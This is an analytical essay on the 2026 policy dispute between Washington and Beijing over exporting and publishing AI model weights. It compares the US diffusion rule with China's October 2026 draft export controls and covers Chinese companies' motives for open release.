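Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Lei make the legal case for open release in *从代码开源到权重开放*, a June 2026 article on the shift from open code to open weights. They treat publication as a strategic choice, arguing that it helps offset the American "blockade" on computing power by spreading Chinese technology abroad and letting Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the models.

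Their legal argument rests on the principle that American export law does not cover published information. Otherwise, the law could affect a Chinese model in two ways. A download to Brazil from Hugging Face, the American website where developers share models, could count as an export from the United States. And under the diffusion rule, BIS claimed control over closed weights trained abroad on chips subject to American rules. Publishing the weights removes both problems. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports Zhang Huibin and Xu's conclusion that Chinese models can spread worldwide as a "technological spillover" that American regulators find hard to block.

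Zhang Huibin and Xu also explain why a government would want the weights themselves. A foreign closed model sends data abroad, cannot be inspected, and may stop working if its owner cuts off the service. A domestic closed model keeps data in the country and can be inspected, but its owner can still cut off the service. The order to Anthropic that same month illustrated this last risk.

They are candid about what China gains. Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, makes the same point as a criticism, arguing that China gives the weights away to sell the products around them and control the dependency that results. Still, customers are less dependent on an open Chinese model than on a closed American one, because they keep the weights.

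### Does Washington have a legal tool?

Cheung and Wang go further than the two Chinese scholars. They write that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights because it withdrew the diffusion rule without replacing it. That claim is too broad, since the Commerce Department can evidently restrict unpublished weights one company at a time, without a general rule. According to Mayer Brown, the department's June letter to Anthropic covered any export or re-export of the two models and any transfer of them within a foreign country. The legal doubts about that letter mainly concerned customers who only used the models over the internet, while sending the weights abroad is an export on almost any reading.

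The narrower claim by Zhang Huibin and Xu still holds because it concerns published weights, and a letter of this kind works only on things that export law covers. It is less clear whether the department could use such a letter to stop an American company from publishing its weights.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* describes a dispute among American officials and companies over whether developers should be allowed to release the weights of their most advanced models. The freedom to publish weights was among the best evidence against the monopoly charge. If Washington ended that freedom, critics in China would have a much stronger case, but against the new policy, not the diffusion rule.

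### Why Chinese companies publish

Z.ai, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released its GLM-5.2 model on 13 June, the day after the letter to Anthropic. It advertised access without borders and used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model with hardly any conditions. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say the timing was no coincidence. They also point to the city government of Rio de Janeiro, which published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The advertising may well have been a response to the letter, but the models probably were not. Training and testing a model takes far longer than a day or two, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before the letter was sent.

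Foreign customers had also already been moving to Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open models grew from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The June order probably contributed to this shift. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, expected most foreigners who lost access to switch to Chinese models that were "good enough" and much cheaper.

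Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their weights, too. In mid-July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that scored above Claude Fable 5 on a ranking for building web pages. Three days later Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once it published the weights on 27 July, other companies could run the model on their own chips. In an interview that Cheung and Wang cite, Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because people there "just don't accept your API".

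In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) add prestige and a wish to undermine American laboratories' revenue to the motives for releasing models openly. Companies with other ways to earn money are less committed to openness. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, offered its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through an API, but resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

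Chinese state media prefer to present openness as a principle. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, China Daily's *AI development should be innovative, inclusive and cooperative, not zero-sum* (2026) accused closed-model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic of "locking the dividends of AI progress within a handful of enterprises". Wang Yuanfeng, writing for Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times, called the American preference for closed models an attempt at "winning alone" (独赢).

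These articles make something like the monopoly charge about closed weights, which Chinese commentators had hardly done while the diffusion rule stood. But they accuse companies of choosing a selfish business model, not BIS of using safety as a pretext, and their criticism would apply equally to ByteDance.

### American moves against Chinese open models

K3 also revived efforts in Washington to keep Chinese open models out of the American market. Zhang Yiyi's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026), published in Global Times, covers these efforts, drawing on a report by the American news site Axios. In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against such models, but officials who worried about innovation blocked the rules. Instead of a ban, one person familiar with the new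 discussions expected slower methods, such as government purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models.

Zhang Huibin and Xu are right about export law, but export law is only part of what Washington can do. Washington can also make using K3 expensive or embarrassing for a company in Ohio, even though it cannot easily stop a company in Kenya from downloading the model.

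Two experts whom the state press had quoted on the diffusion rule in January 2025 now spoke openly of monopoly. Ma Jihua, the telecom analyst, said the United States wanted to contain China's chips and models to keep its dominance and "reap outsized profits from its technological monopoly". Zhou Mi, of the Commerce Ministry's think tank, said such a monopoly was becoming difficult to sustain. A ban on Chinese models would be better evidence of commercial motives than the weights control was, because it would shield American companies from a cheaper competitor. American officials might also have security reasons, such as fear of flaws hidden in the weights. But barring American companies from using K3 would not keep it from a terrorist elsewhere. The rest of the world could still use K3, so "protectionism" describes such a ban better than "monopoly".

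Washington also accused Moonshot of distillation, or training K3 on American models' answers, and threatened investigations and sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and said distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

### Proposals to keep some weights at home

Chinese scholars have discussed which models should not be published. In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" but, like many Chinese scholars, worried that nobody can recall published weights or trace where they go. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had made nearly the same point about leaked weights in January 2025.

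Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control at the roundtable. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file it with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers of core technology bearing on national security would, in principle, either not publish it or share it only within a strictly controlled circle. This last level is stricter than anything in the diffusion rule.

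Huang Li, whose research has support from a major national fund, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or help find weaknesses in computer systems. These are the dangers BIS named, and Huang's standard is arguably better than a threshold of 10^26 training operations because it is based on what a model can do. But it is also very broad. Any good programming model can find some weaknesses in software, so a strict reading would put most leading Chinese models on the list.

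Some people advocate both openness and control. Zhang Huibin, for example, argues that open weights serve China's interests but also supports regulating models by level of risk. Cheung and Wang describe no proposals that treat the danger of publishing powerful weights as something Americans made up.

### The Commerce Ministry's talks

On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models over the past month. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the talks covered both closed and open models, including some not yet released. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, describes simple licences for weaker models and closer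 control and monitoring for stronger ones. Officials also discussed punishing leaks and theft of AI technology under the National Security Law.

According to a later report, OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, regulators were considering limits on foreigners' downloads of model weights, while still letting them use the models as a service. BIS had chosen the same arrangement in the diffusion rule. But the regulators said they worried that Western buyers would acquire China's advanced technologies and star start-ups, which is at least as much a commercial concern as a safety one.

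Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), a consultancy note, suggested that Beijing had watched Washington work with companies to control dangerous models like Mythos and wanted to be able to do the same. This is plausible, since the talks began around the time of the order to Anthropic, but the anonymous accounts do not establish it. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* pointed out that officials had decided nothing and that the tiered scheme came from a scholars' roundtable.

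Stanford researcher Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster expected limits only when the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. The best Chinese models were roughly six months behind the American ones, so Chinese officials could expect any new kind of danger to appear in the United States first.

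The size of the models also makes publishing them seem less risky. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run China's largest models on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has the computing power, already has stronger models. Just holding K3 in memory takes 35 H100 chips, since its 2.8 trillion weights fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each and a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. But size offers limited protection, because compression can reduce the number of chips needed and a criminal group could rent them.

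### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The others are in biomedicine and solar power.

China's draft export controls would ban some AI exports outright. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reports that the ban would cover large models trained on China's "core data", the most protected category in Chinese data law, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. DIGITIMES's *China's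 proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the most capable general models as a main target.

In published answers about the draft, a ministry spokesperson said that tools that generate malicious code could be used against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger national security and humanity's common security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained them. The ministry said it was following international practice and was not targeting any country.

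Compared with the diffusion rule, the draft treats model weights as follows.

| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use through apps and APIs | No new restriction | Outside the controls |
| Running a controlled model on servers abroad | Licence, with an exception for companies from the United States and listed allies | Licence, with near-automatic approval in lower-risk cases such as the developer's own cloud |
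| Publishing new weights | Free | Near-automatic licence for controlled technology |
| Weights already published | Outside the control | Outside the controls |
| Models made abroad | Covered if trained on chips subject to US rules | The test is whether restricted technology moves out of China |
| Favoured partners | Eighteen allied destinations | Easier terms for some projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization |
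| Status in early December 2026 | Never enforced, repealed | Draft, with registration already compulsory |

In both systems, the control would fall mainly on models that companies keep closed. A bank in São Paulo, for example, could use a controlled Chinese model over the internet, but the developer would need a licence to install it on the bank's own servers. If the developer published the weights, the bank could download them without a licence.

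China's draft is stricter than the American rule in one respect, because the developer of a controlled model would have to apply before publishing it. The ministry says approval would come almost as soon as the developer reports the release, but the ministry would still know about the release beforehand. The easier terms for publication presumably don't cover technologies on the prohibited list.

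The draft had not ended open release. By 22 October DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax had registered to publish models and license them abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports this and notes that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's newest weights were public in the same week.

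The public could comment until 15 November. The ministry does not seem to have issued a final list by early December, so the prohibitions and licences are still proposals, but registration has been required since 16 October. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign buyer take control of the company that owns it. This also applies to exports that were already under way on that date.

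### Can Beijing call the same step a pretext?

The draft gives American officials an obvious answer to their Chinese critics. Beijing now says that national security can justify keeping some model weights at home. If so, Washington's restrictions on weights are not by themselves evidence that its security reasons were false. Critics have to point to something else in the American rule, such as whom BIS exempted or how it set the chip quotas.

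This does not prove that BIS was sincere, since one government can adopt a measure honestly and another dishonestly. Beijing's own motives may also be mixed. Besides malicious code, the draft covers solar technology, such as engineering for polysilicon production lines with a capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes a year. The ministry cites the use of solar power in spacecraft and defence, but a polysilicon plant's output has little to do with whether an army uses its product. China leads the world in making solar panels and has an economic reason to keep the technology. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) defend the list as necessary for national security and to prevent "the outflow of core technologies".

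Both governments probably fear misuse and also want to protect the technologies in which they lead. This is more likely than the cynical explanation that both use security as a cover. If Chinese officials can have both motives, BIS officials could too.

In January 2025, Beijing's ministries did not call controls on model weights illegitimate in principle, which weakens the charge that China has been inconsistent. Models had also become much more capable by October 2026, so a government could reasonably have been relaxed about weights at the time of the diffusion rule and worried about them later. The charge applies more strongly to commentators who treat restricting a model as proof of a monopoly, as Du Hengfeng nearly did in June.

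### How Chinese authors could reply

The best defence of the charge is that China would control only its own technology, while the United States tried to control what others build. BIS claimed jurisdiction over some closed weights trained abroad and limited how many chips the middle group of countries could buy. The Chinese draft contains no such claim about models. But this defence does not cover the ordinary case, in which an American laboratory needed a licence to send its own weights abroad, and China is proposing much the same for its laboratories.

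Chinese officials have made the points in this reply separately but have not combined them. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said the test was whether restricted technology moved from China to another country, and the Foreign Ministry attacked "long-arm jurisdiction" again in November 2026, when BIS restricted remote computing. The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction is compatible with the Chinese draft. No Chinese author seems to have used the difference to explain why China's control on weights is legitimate and the US control is not.

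Another possible reply is that if Washington restricts its models, Beijing may do the same. The ministry comes close to this when it says that all the major economies have imposed export controls of some kind on these technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also places the draft in the context of competition with Washington. But this reply considerably weakens the monopoly charge, because a ministry that cites other countries' controls as normal practice cannot easily argue that such controls are illegitimate in themselves. And if the Chinese controls were mere retaliation, the security reasons given for them would be a pretext. The ministry avoids that difficulty by saying the draft is not aimed at anyone.

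Chinese authors most often stress how much China would still share. The ministry says that the great majority of AI technology could still be exported freely, and analysts in Global Times say the list will not impede exchange. Chen's proposal also has light rules for ordinary models and strict ones for the most advanced. This is a weak contrast with American law, because BIS also chose not to control smaller models or any published weights. The contrast between the two countries' companies is much stronger, since in 2026 the best American models were closed, while Moonshot published a model that competed with them. Foreign users benefit from that whatever the motive, but companies decide whether to publish, and Alibaba has already changed its mind twice.

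The ministry's promise of easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization complicates the claim to generosity. China founded the organisation in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and Xinhua reports that the draft would ease exports needed for training, shared technology and joint rule-making among them. The ministry has not said how much easier the terms would be. If they determined who may hold a controlled Chinese model, China would have its own list of favoured countries, and Guo Jiakun's January 2025 complaint about sorting the world into tiers would apply to Beijing too.
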